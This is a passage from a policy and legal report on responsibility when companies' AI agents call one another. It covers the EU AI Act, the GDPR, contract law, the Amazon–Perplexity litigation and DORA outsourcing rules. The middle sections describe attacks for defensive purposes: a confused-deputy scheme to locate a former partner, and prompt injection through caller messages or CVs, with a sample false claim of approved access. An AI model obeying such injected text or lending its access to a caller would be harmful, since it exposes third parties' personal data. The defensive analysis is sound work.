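Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer can do this for its hiring agent, and the recruiting firm can do it for its own, but neither can give its staff authority over another company's agent. An overseer may therefore meet every legal requirement and still lack the power to correct the screening firm's report.

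The deployer must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which makes the duty easier to fulfil than it sounds. If the instructions list late or missing reports as the problems to watch for, the recruiting firm complies by watching for those, and it can miss a wrong conviction in a report. Whether the duty protects anyone depends largely on how well the provider wrote the instructions.

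Suspending use requires the least cooperation from other companies. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use of a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the system. The recruiting firm can stop using its own agent even if it can't see how the next agent works. But the duty applies only once the firm has reason to suspect a danger, and suspending its own agent doesn't stop work already running elsewhere.

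Deployers must also keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, usually for at least six months, if the logs are under their control, and providers have a similar duty. These rules partly make up for A2A's lack of a minimum retention period, and a firm that kept its task records only in memory would be taking a serious legal risk. If every agent in the hiring chain is high-risk, somebody will hold each part of the record for six months. The employer still has no right to read the other firms' parts, though an authority can ask for them.

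The rejected candidate has more useful rights. A deployer must tell people when it uses a high-risk Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If she asked, the recruiting firm would have to tell her about the conviction, and she would see the error at once. It would probably be too late for this job, but she could keep the false record from hurting her next application.

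### Reporting incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a rejection based on another person's criminal record could qualify. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of it. Deadlines are shorter for deaths and for the most widespread or disruptive cases.

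An opaque chain makes it hard to recognise when there is something to report. The recruiting firm knows that it dropped a candidate but has no reason to doubt the conviction. The screening firm could discover the wrong match but doesn't know that the recruiting firm dropped the candidate because of it. Nugteren's brief for the Quebec research institute Mila, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes the same problem for authorities. Each provider reports what its own logs show, and no authority receives a complete account. Reports on the most powerful general-purpose models go to the AI Office, while those on high-risk systems go to national authorities.

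Finding the cause of a failure is difficult even with full access. In research by Zhang and others that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the failure logs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases.

The Act lets a provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later, so the screening firm doesn't have to prove what happened at the recruiting firm before it contacts the authority. If the screening firm reports a faulty update promptly and lists the clients that received its results, the authority can trace the consequences by asking those clients. A case that neither firm identifies as an incident will go unreported unless one of them gets information from the candidate or the other firm.

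### What model companies must document

Model companies can perform their main duty without inspecting anyone's agent. Under Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, they must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The recruiting firm receives this information about the model it builds on. It isn't entitled to documents about the screening firm's model, and the employer isn't entitled to documents about either model.

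These documents also describe a model more or less on its own. As Nugteren observes, a company can't document behaviour that arises only when its model interacts with external systems the company doesn't control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists collusion and poor coordination between agents as tendencies to evaluate, but a test of one model's tendencies won't show how two firms' agents will handle a doubtful criminal record.

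Model companies are the only firms in the chain whose main duties are already in force, and the Commission has begun to use its powers. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. Those questions concern agents that broke into other companies' systems, so the answers wouldn't reveal a screening agent that mistakes one person for another while working as its owner intended.

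### Whether contracts are enough

The Act can be read as already covering chains of agents, provided that firms write the contracts it calls for. According to the Commission's FAQ, existing definitions cover agents, and Article 25(4) calls for the contracts. The best argument for this reading is that a firm can't lawfully build an unknown agent into a high-risk system if it can't get the necessary agreement. On this reading, the Act limits which agents a firm may let its own agent choose at run time.

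Some of Nannini and colleagues' conclusions fit this argument, although they also identify serious difficulties with transparency in chains of several parties. They say the provider's basic task is to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A recruiting firm can do that for five named suppliers but not for every agent with a public card. They also conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. On that view, the Act requires the firm to wait or build something simpler.

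The Future Society, a non-profit that published a report on agents under the Act in 2025, is harder to classify. It works within the existing law, but Nannini and colleagues quote its conclusion that the coming technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". According to Nugteren, it also argues that the new ways agents create risk may justify expanding the list of high-risk uses. Contracts can hardly be enough if the standards behind them are inadequate and many agents fall outside the high-risk rules.

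Nugteren argues most directly that the Act leaves gaps. The Act assumes that each provider can assess the risks within its own control, but this assumption fails when behaviour emerges from interactions between different firms' agents. Providers must analyse foreseeable risks before a sale, but no provider can test its agent with every possible partner. After the sale, providers must, where relevant, analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems. Each provider sees only its own side of the interaction, and no mechanism exists for combining their findings. Agents under separate control may also cause harm together without serving any high-risk purpose, and the Commission's rule on combined systems doesn't apply in that case.

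Nugteren cites an experiment as evidence that safe parts can make an unsafe whole: two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% separately. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, the paper that reports the experiment, shows what someone can achieve by combining models on purpose, not what happens when two firms' agents make a mistake by accident.

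For the hiring chain, the contract reading is stronger. Every main link has a high-risk provider with a duty to make an agreement, and the argument that an agent may not call other companies' agents without one is hard to rebut. But it depends on treating the remote agent as part of the system, and a firm that regards the screening report as a purchased document will dispute that. The argument that the Act leaves gaps is stronger where no firm has high-risk duties, as in advertising.

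### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix needs no new law. A firm can restrict its agent to suppliers that have already signed an agreement, and have a person approve each new supplier. The firm loses automatic discovery of new agents, which is one of A2A's attractions, but a recruiting firm doesn't often need a new screening firm.

Nugteren proposes templates that would help buyers specify how an agent must identify itself, what it must log and how it must coordinate with others. These would improve the contracts rather than replace them. She also wants standards for verifiable agent identities and for logging across providers, and a requirement that providers disclose when they haven't tested a system with other agents. This disclosure would take little effort and would at least stop buyers from assuming that such a test had taken place.

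She recommends that providers test for typical difficulties, such as conflicting instructions or partners with different goals, rather than every combination. She would have the firms that see an agent's real surroundings do most of this testing. That is sensible for a single company's system, but in the hiring chain each firm would again be testing the part it can already see.

Nugteren wants the AI Office to develop joint investigations of incidents across providers, and a channel through which users, researchers and civil society groups can report suspected failures. The channel suits errors like the mistaken conviction, which the person harmed is often the first to recognise. If twenty candidates of different recruiting firms complained to the same body, it could notice that the same agent had screened them all.

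Yousefi and others propose a more drastic change, which would make any sufficiently autonomous agent high-risk whatever its field. Nugteren thinks the principle deserves serious consideration but would judge agents by how far they act on their own initiative and how sensitive their tools are. Such a threshold could bring advertising agents with large budgets under the oversight duties. It could also require heavy paperwork for agents that can do little damage, and it wouldn't let any firm see further along the chain.

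### Guidelines that have not appeared

The Commission could settle several of these questions without changing the law. In December 2025 it announced that the AI Office would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The Commission also plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. According to the May 2026 draft on high-risk systems, the value-chain guidelines are still in preparation, and more detailed explanations of when a firm becomes a provider under Article 25(1) will follow.

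The Commission does not appear to have published them by the end of November 2026. That month it was still consulting on another item from its list, a template that certain deployers will use to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, discussed agents on 16 November as a possible subject for its future work.

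Useful guidelines would specify who the provider is when agents assemble a combined service themselves, and whether terms accepted by software count as a written agreement. Recruiting and screening firms will probably sign contracts that run past December 2027 before the Commission publishes such guidelines. They can divide the duties provisionally, name the firm that will act as provider of the combined service, and agree to reopen those clauses once the guidelines are published.

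## What a firm owes when another company's agent calls its own

The screening firm can't wait for those guidelines before deciding how to treat incoming requests. Other companies' software already sends its agent questions about people the firm has never met, and the firm is responsible for what its agent does in response. Apart from the AI Act, its duties come mainly from data protection law, contract law and its agreement with the recruiting firm. The A2A specification also lists things an agent "must" do, but an agent that doesn't do them only fails to conform to the standard, unless a law or contract also requires them.

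### From request to report

Suppose the recruiting firm's agent asks the screening firm's agent for a criminal record check on Ana Ferreira for a software job in Lisbon. The login identifies the recruiting firm's account but may not identify the employer that wants the check, so the screening firm has to ask for the employer's name separately.

A firm that has never dealt with the caller needs more than a login. AGNTCY offers an Agent Badge, a signed credential that contains the agent's card and links it to an organisation. Anyone can verify a badge without knowing the caller, but AGNTCY cautions that verification only establishes where the badge came from, and that trusting its issuer is a separate decision. A fraudster could register a recruiting company and obtain a genuine badge for it, so a member of staff should look into each new client before the firm's agent accepts the client's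 first task.

The screening firm should also verify the authority the caller claims. The recruiting firm's contract might cover court records but not credit records, and its agent might write that Ferreira has consented. The screening firm should ask for evidence it can check, such as a confirmation from Ferreira herself. A2A leaves the rules for this to each firm and, as AGNTCY points out, only suggests what a firm may consider, including the skill requested, the action attempted, the firm's data policies and the token's scope.

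A firm may need to refuse or question even a properly authorised request. The law may forbid a private company to search criminal records for this job. If the request leaves out the date of birth, the agent should set the task to "input required" and ask for it, because the agent confused two women when it searched by name alone.

While the agent works, the firm should log the request, the login, each record the agent opened and why it linked that record to Ferreira. It should also log who approved the report and who received it. It can log a court's case number instead of copying the file, so that it doesn't build a second collection of strangers' convictions.

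A message asking the firm to stop may come from someone other than its client. If the recruiting firm cancels, the agent should end the search, pass the cancellation to any supplier it has hired, and report which work it couldn't stop. The employer and the candidate have no task to cancel under A2A, but the firm can still treat a message from either as a warning and hold the report until someone has looked at it. People could abuse this to delay a rival's application, but a hold of an hour or two would do little damage compared with reporting a false conviction.

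### The confused deputy

The screening firm's agent can usually open far more records than its callers can. This exposes it to the confused deputy problem, in which a caller gets an agent to use access that the caller lacks.

The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. He described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing file. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one of them chose the billing file. That customer didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing information.

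Suppose, in the hiring chain, that a man at a small recruiting firm wants to find his former partner. She never applied for a job, but he has the firm's agent order a background check on her and ask for her current address "to confirm identity". The firm's login is valid, so the screening agent looks her up through its own account at a commercial database, which gives access to addresses as well as court records. The database's operator sees an ordinary query from a paying customer. The man gets her address without any login failing.

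To prevent this, the screening firm should limit each lookup by the caller's rights as well as its agent's:

permitted = C ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose the calling agent may request court and education records, and the firm's agent has an account that can open those as well as credit and address records. If the task needs only court records, the firm's agent may open only court records.

Ordinary software has to make this comparison before each lookup, and it should take the caller's identity from the verified login. If the language model makes the comparison instead, a persuasive message can change the result.

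Limiting an agent to the data its caller may see is sometimes too strict. The screening firm's agent may need an address to tell two women apart even though the recruiting firm has no right to see it. The screening firm can then let its agent read the address and have software remove it before the report goes out.

Restricting the kinds of record a firm can order still wouldn't protect the woman if the man asked only for court records, which his firm may order. The screening firm would need evidence that she is a candidate. The best evidence is her own confirmation, preferably through a national electronic ID, because if the screening firm contacted her by email, the man could supply an address he controls.

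Programmers often avoid the problem by having the agent use the caller's token instead of its own account, but that doesn't work with a commercial database that accepts only the screening firm's account.

### Why a caller's message is untrusted input

The screening agent's model receives the caller's message as text alongside the firm's own instructions, and it can't reliably tell the two apart. A message might claim that "our compliance team has approved full access". An honest caller can also unknowingly forward hostile text, for example in a candidate's CV, so a valid login doesn't make the message's contents trustworthy.

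The firm should therefore treat the message as a description of what the caller wants. It should never let the message change what its agent may open, which account the agent uses or where the agent sends the report. If the recruiting agent declares a court-record check in advance but then asks for a credit history in its message, the remote agent should reject the message or pause and request authorization, as AGNTCY recommends.

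A stronger design uses two agents. The first reads the message but holds no credentials and can only fill in a form with the candidate's name, date of birth and the type of check. Ordinary software validates the form and passes it to the second agent, which has the database login and never sees the original message. A hidden instruction would have to fit into a date field or a short name field. The firm loses some flexibility, because a useful note such as "she changed her surname in 2019" cannot reach the second agent unless the form has a field for former names.

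### Controller or processor

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, a firm's duties depend on whether it decides why and how to use the data (a controller) or uses the data on a controller's behalf (a processor).

The screening firm is probably a processor if it checks only the people its client names, searches the agreed sources and keeps nothing for itself. If it adds the results to its own database and reuses them for other clients, it is a controller for that use.

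Controllers and processors are harder to tell apart when an agent chooses its own method. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, let a processor choose technical details such as the software, but leave the controller to decide which data to use, about whom, for how long and who has access. If the request is only "check this candidate" and the screening agent decides to search credit records and social media as well, it has made a controller's decision. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that does this counts as a controller for that processing. The firm can therefore end up with a controller's duties although nobody there chose them, much as it can accidentally become a provider under the AI Act.

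As a processor, the firm needs a written contract under Article 28, which can be electronic. It may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions. If it believes an instruction breaks data protection law, it must tell the controller immediately, so it can't let its agent obey every request.

This rule gives a cancellation a legal force it lacks in A2A. When a controller cancels a check, it withdraws the instruction that allowed the processor to search, so a screening firm that keeps searching court records has no instruction to rely on, even if its agent has replied "task not cancelable". Once the service ends, the screening firm must delete or return the data, as the controller chooses, unless a law requires it to keep a copy. A recruiting firm that suspects a mistaken identity can therefore ask for the record with the two dates of birth before the screening firm deletes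 it.

The screening firm also needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, such as the small search firm. The authorisation can be general, but then the screening firm must announce each new processor and give the controller a chance to object. If an agent finds a search firm through its Agent Card and hires it seconds later, the controller has no time to object. In practice, the screening firm has to restrict its agent to suppliers that the controller already knows about. These should normally include the company that hosts the agent's language model, because it receives the candidate's details.

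Article 28(4) requires the screening firm to impose the same data protection duties on the search firm by contract, which lawyers call flow-down. If the search firm fails to meet them, the screening firm remains fully liable to the controller. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board advised that controllers should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available. If the employer is the controller, it should therefore know who both firms are, even if A2A reveals little about them.

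A controller has duties to the candidate herself. If the screening firm is a controller and Ferreira disputes the conviction, Article 18 lets her require the firm to restrict its use of the record while it checks the record's accuracy. This is close to a pause command, and A2A has no such command, even for the employer. If the firm corrects the record, it must normally tell everyone who received the false version. But it generally has up to a month to respond to her request, and she can't make one until she learns of the report.

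Article 10 adds a condition for processing criminal records, whichever role the firm has. Unless a public authority controls the processing, EU or national law must authorise it and provide safeguards. A login and a token don't provide that authorisation, so the firm needs a list of the countries and types of job for which its agent may run criminal record checks.

### When agents make a contract

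The recruiting firm's agent also makes a deal when it orders a check. Suppose it orders 6,000 checks at €40 each instead of six, and the screening agent accepts. The bill is €240,000 instead of €240, and no employee at either firm has seen the order.

In the United States, the recruiting firm can't escape the contract just because no person approved it. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The act leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. It lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with a company's software, but this doesn't apply to mistakes between two companies' agents. If the firms have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the firm that did can avoid the effect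 of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.

Otherwise, the law of mistake applies. American courts may release a party from a contract if it made a serious mistake about a basic assumption and the other side had reason to know of the mistake. The recruiting firm could argue that a supplier that was used to orders of six to ten checks had good reason to doubt an order for 6,000.

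The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), lets the parties agree on how to decide whose act an automated action is. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The other party may not rely on the action if it knew or ought to have known that this person couldn't reasonably have expected it. A model law binds companies only once a state enacts it.

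Since 2004, Portugal, where the job is, has applied the ordinary law of mistake to contracts that computers make without human involvement. The mistaken party can challenge the contract if the other side ought to have noticed the error, for instance by using software that detects input errors. A Portuguese court could therefore ask why the screening firm had no check on the size of orders.

Courts have had more trouble deciding what a company "knew" when only its software was involved. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut its software off from outside prices, and a program run by the trader B2C2 sold Ether on the exchange at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, but in 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that it had no right to. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and found that he hadn't set out to exploit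 a mistake.

That test suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Nobody programmed the screening agent's response to an order for 6,000 checks. If the agent's log contains "this quantity is probably an error" and the agent accepts anyway, a court would have to decide whether the firm knew what its agent had written. Under a "should have known" standard, the log would be damaging evidence, but having no log or size limit would also be a weak defence.

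### Refusing a caller that hides its identity

A company can generally choose its customers, subject to its existing contracts and to competition and discrimination law. The screening firm can therefore require callers to identify themselves and turn away those that don't. This is simple over A2A, because the Agent Card lists the login requirements and the server can refuse callers that don't meet them. Turning agents away from a public website is harder, as the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows.

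Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop from a user's own Amazon account. Judge Smith recounts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have shown Amazon when an agent was active and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 a district court granted a temporary ban because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted.

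On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms. The hacking law punishes a person or company that "accesses" a computer without authorization. Smith reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Instead, they receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

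The ruling is narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity might access Amazon's servers on different facts, and whether it could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's next attempt to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

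Amazon then relied more on contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating its conditions of use. The next day it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported the latest ruling on 1 December: a California federal judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. At this stage a judge decides only whether a claim could succeed if the allegations are true, so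 Amazon still has to prove them.

Amazon argues that an agent buying for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity defends internet users' right to choose whatever AI they want. Both have money at stake, since Amazon sells its own AI agents and Perplexity says that agents don't look at Amazon's advertising. I find Amazon's case for requiring agents to identify themselves stronger than its case for letting businesses exclude them. A shop that knows a buyer is an agent can investigate errors and warn the agent's operator, and the customer loses little if the agent identifies itself. But the shop can also use that information to shut out a competitor, which is what Perplexity fears.

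Amazon's terms also bind the shopper and not Meta, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out. The article adds that robots.txt, a website's file of rules for what automated visitors may read, was no help because Meta's documentation gives no name for Muse that Amazon could list. Similarly, the screening firm's agreement with the recruiting firm doesn't bind the employer.

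The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would probably protect the recruiting firm less than it protected Perplexity. In an A2A exchange, the calling firm's own server usually contacts the receiving firm's server, so it would be hard to argue that only a user had accessed it.

### Law, contract and guidance

The table assumes that the candidate is in the EU, except where it mentions US law.

| What the screening firm should do | Status |
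|---|---|
| Have legal authority to search criminal records | Law |
| Follow documented instructions, get approval for sub-processors and pass duties on to them | Law if it is a processor; the contract supplies the details |
| Correct a false record and tell those who received it | Law if it is a controller |
| Prevent misuse of its agent's wide access | Law in general terms, since the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk; the particular checks are guidance |
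| Honour an order that its agent accepted | Contract, which the law enforces with exceptions for mistakes |
| Confirm a cancellation within a set time and have someone on call at night | Contract |
| Check permissions on every A2A operation | A2A specification; binding if a law or contract requires it |
| Verify badges and split the work between two agents | Guidance |
| Ask whether a person approved an unusual request | Contract if the firms agreed on it; otherwise unsettled |

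### Valid credentials or a person to call

The last entry is the hardest to settle. A receiving firm has good arguments for relying on a valid credential alone. Credentials exist so that it doesn't have to investigate every caller, and the calling firm can best control its own agent. If the screening firm asked for a person's approval each time, recruiters would soon be approving requests without reading them. The calling agent's answer may also be worthless, because a faulty or hijacked agent can reply that a manager has approved.

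On the other hand, a credential only shows which account sent the request. It may be stolen, as some were in the Hugging Face attack, or the agent using it may be following a hidden instruction. The person harmed may also have no contract with either firm. Ferreira can't negotiate better controls with the recruiting firm, so the screening firm may be the last company able to protect her.

Existing law sometimes requires a firm to do more than confirm that a request is authorized. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell background reports to have their clients identify themselves and certify what the reports are for. The company must make a reasonable effort to verify both before it sends a new client anything. In English law, a bank that has good reason to suspect a customer's representative of fraud must make inquiries before it pays. In 2019 the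 UK Supreme Court held the investment firm Daiwa liable for paying out about $204 million on the orders of a client company's director, who had authority to sign, despite obvious signs that he was defrauding the company. A court might not extend this duty to other trades or to software, but the same reasoning applies well there, because valid authorization doesn't reasonably excuse a supplier that ignores strong signs of misuse.

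Firms that deploy agents under agreed rules can settle the question in advance. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement federated governance and contrast it with open environments that have no central authority. The screening firm can safely rely on credentials more often with a partner whose controls it knows than with an unknown company that has just found its Agent Card.

I think the screening firm should accept routine requests on credentials alone and call a person about unusual ones, which it has to define beforehand. For a client that normally orders six to ten checks per vacancy, the firm might hold any order above 50 and any request for a type of record the client has never used. Staff should call a number that the client gave when it signed the contract, since a hijacked agent could supply a false one. If nobody answers, the firm can finish the client's ordinary checks and keep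 the unusual order on hold.

A rule like this would catch the order for 6,000 checks. It would miss the man looking for his former partner, because he needs only one ordinary-looking request, and if he is the recruiting firm's contact, he will answer the call himself. To catch him, the screening firm would have to ask the woman he is looking for.

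## Outsourcing and subcontracting rules in finance as a model

The screening firm can largely decide for itself which orders to question and which suppliers to hire, but a bank in its position would have much less choice. Banks have outsourced work for decades, and supervisors have written detailed rules about what a bank must know about its suppliers and those suppliers' subcontractors. The rules start from the principle that a bank may outsource a task but stays responsible for the result.

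The EU's main rules on technology suppliers are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Under Article 28, firms that buy information and communication technology (ICT) services "remain fully responsible" for their legal obligations (reproduced in Springlex, *Article 28 General principles*, 2022).

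Suppose a bank's lending agent decides on personal loans. To confirm an applicant's income, it calls the agent of an income-checking firm, which sends the applicant's payslips to a document-reading firm's agent. That agent misreads a monthly salary of €3,200 as €320, and the bank's agent refuses the loan. The supervisor treats the refusal as the bank's own decision, so the bank can't defend itself by blaming the document-reading firm. The bank may be able to recover money from the income-checking firm under their contract.

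This rule determines which firm the supervisor will pursue, but it protects the applicant only if the bank can influence how the other two firms work. Most of DORA's rules on suppliers are meant to give the bank that influence.

### From risk assessment to exit plan

The strictest rules cover "critical or important" functions. Under the EU definition (EUR-Lex), a function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair the firm's finances or services, or if its failure would materially impair the firm's compliance with financial law. Deciding on loans probably qualifies at a bank that earns much of its income from them, but answering questions about opening hours doesn't.

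Before signing a contract with the income-checking firm, the bank must investigate the firm, look for conflicts of interest and assess the risks. For a critical function, it must also consider whether it could easily replace the firm and whether it already depends on it for other important work. If the contract allows subcontracting, the bank must also assess whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would keep it from fully monitoring the work.

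The bank records every contract for ICT services in a register. It reports new arrangements to its supervisor at least once a year, gives timely notice of planned contracts for critical functions, and provides the full register on request. The GDPR's rules on sub-processors have a similar effect, but only for personal data.

Article 30 requires the contract to be a single written document that describes the services, names the countries or regions where the supplier will provide them, and states whether the supplier may subcontract critical work. The contract must also require the supplier to help if an incident occurs, either free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand. For critical functions, it must also set precise performance targets and give the bank and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit."

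The bank's contracts must also let it terminate if, for example, the supplier seriously breaks the law or has shown weaknesses in managing its risks. For critical functions, the bank needs a documented and tested exit plan that identifies other suppliers or a way to bring the work back in-house.

### Rules for the second hop

DORA left the details of subcontracting to a separate standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025), which covers only services that support critical or important functions. The standard entered into force on 22 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 supplementing DORA* (2025).

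| Stage | What the standard requires | In the lending chain |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | The bank decides whether the supplier may subcontract. The supplier must be able to assess its subcontractors and name them, and the bank must assess what would happen if one failed | The bank learns which firm will read the payslips, and where |
| In the contract | The supplier answers for its subcontractors' work and monitors it. It passes on duties about security, contingency plans and reporting | The document-reading firm must let the bank and its supervisor inspect it, just as the income-checking firm does |
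| Before a material change | The supplier gives notice and waits until the bank approves or the notice period ends without an objection | The income-checking firm can't switch to a cheaper reader overnight |
| If the supplier breaks these rules | The bank may terminate the contract | The bank can leave even if the new reader makes no mistakes |

The employer in the hiring chain could try to negotiate similar rights, but a bank is not allowed to sign without them. This strengthens the bank's position, because every other bank in the EU will make the same demand of the supplier.

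Counting silence as consent weakens the right to object. A bank with 40 suppliers that each make five material changes a year would receive 200 notices, about four a week. If nobody at the bank reads a notice, the change takes effect when the objection period ends.

### The article that the Commission rejected

The first draft of the standard went further. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, sent it to the Commission in July 2024. Article 5 would have required banks themselves to monitor the risks from subcontractors behind critical services. Dillon Eustace's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA* notes that banks could have relied on the supplier's information "where appropriate".

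The Commission rejected the draft on 21 January 2025, four days after DORA began to apply. It considered that the rules on monitoring the subcontracting chain exceeded the authorities' legal powers, because DORA had asked them to specify the conditions for subcontracting. In an opinion of 7 March, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) accepted the deletion of these rules. They added that firms still had to follow DORA's own rule on long chains and the provision on subcontractors in the rules for the register.

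In the final text, the supplier does the routine monitoring, so the income-checking firm watches the document-reading firm and reports to the bank. The bank must have the staff and expertise to monitor the risks of the subcontracted service, and it must reassess them periodically. The bank may use the supplier's assessment of a subcontractor, but this doesn't reduce the bank's responsibility. The preamble also calls it "essential" for firms to identify the overall chain when that chain may be long or complex.

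A bank would therefore take a serious legal risk by ignoring the second hop, but it may well comply if it does little more than read its supplier's reports. Relying on those reports resembles the attestation Tomašev and colleagues proposed, and a careless supplier can undermine it in the same way, by truthfully reporting that all payslips came back on time. Unlike the employer, the bank can also check the document-reading firm directly if it uses its right to send an auditor there.

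### How well firms comply

In 2024, before DORA applied, the European Supervisory Authorities held a rehearsal in which about 1,000 financial firms voluntarily submitted their registers. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. The registers have probably improved since, because firms must now submit them by law. The checks tested whether the data was complete and consistent, but a register could pass them all and still omit a document-reading firm that the bank had never heard of.

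Compliance with the subcontracting standard is harder to measure because the standard sets no final date for updating older contracts. Firms must update them "as soon as it is possible" and document a timeline, so a bank can be following its own timeline and still have contracts without the new audit rights.

Ordinary suppliers change a few times a year, and many firms still had trouble describing them correctly. A bank that uses remote agents that change daily would have to generate its register of them automatically from its own records of outgoing calls.

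### Britain and the United States

In supervisory statement SS2/21, *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks and insurers to secure audit rights, control further outsourcing by their suppliers and plan how to exit the arrangements. It also expects them to assess the risks of supplier arrangements that don't count as outsourcing. Since January 2025, a separate regime has let the financial regulators directly oversee critical third parties designated by the Treasury.

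In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. It lacks the force of law and leaves banks more room to decide how closely to examine each supplier. But it covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise", and the bank remains responsible, as in Europe.

### Singapore's guidance on AI and agents

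Neither the British nor the American document deals specifically with AI agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* quotes an MAS statement that financial institutions "remain accountable for AI used in the services they deliver", including AI that outside companies operate. Each institution should keep an inventory of its AI that lists approved uses and the people accountable. MAS names credit decisions among the uses that need stricter controls.

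For the lending chain, the most useful parts of the guidelines cover suppliers that provide too little information. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* reports that institutions should obtain adequate assurance from AI suppliers and add their own controls where it falls short. If the document-reading firm won't explain how accurate its agent is, the bank could have staff compare a sample of payslips with the agent's readings. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that if a bank still can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. Institutions have until October 2028 to meet these expectations about suppliers.

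The guidelines cover AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*), but MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 about what further guidance is needed for agents.

*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a white paper that MAS published with banks and technology companies in July 2026, focuses more on timing. Agents increasingly work "at a speed beyond practical human intervention", as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) puts it, so the white paper proposes real-time safeguards that keep an agent within limits the institution has set beforehand. Such a safeguard could stop the lending agent from sending payslips to an unknown firm, but the income-checking firm would need to install its own to cover the second hop. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards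 for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes the framework as industry-developed, and Family Wealth Report expects industry pilots and sandbox tests before any wider use, so nobody yet knows how well it works between companies.

### Whether a single call counts

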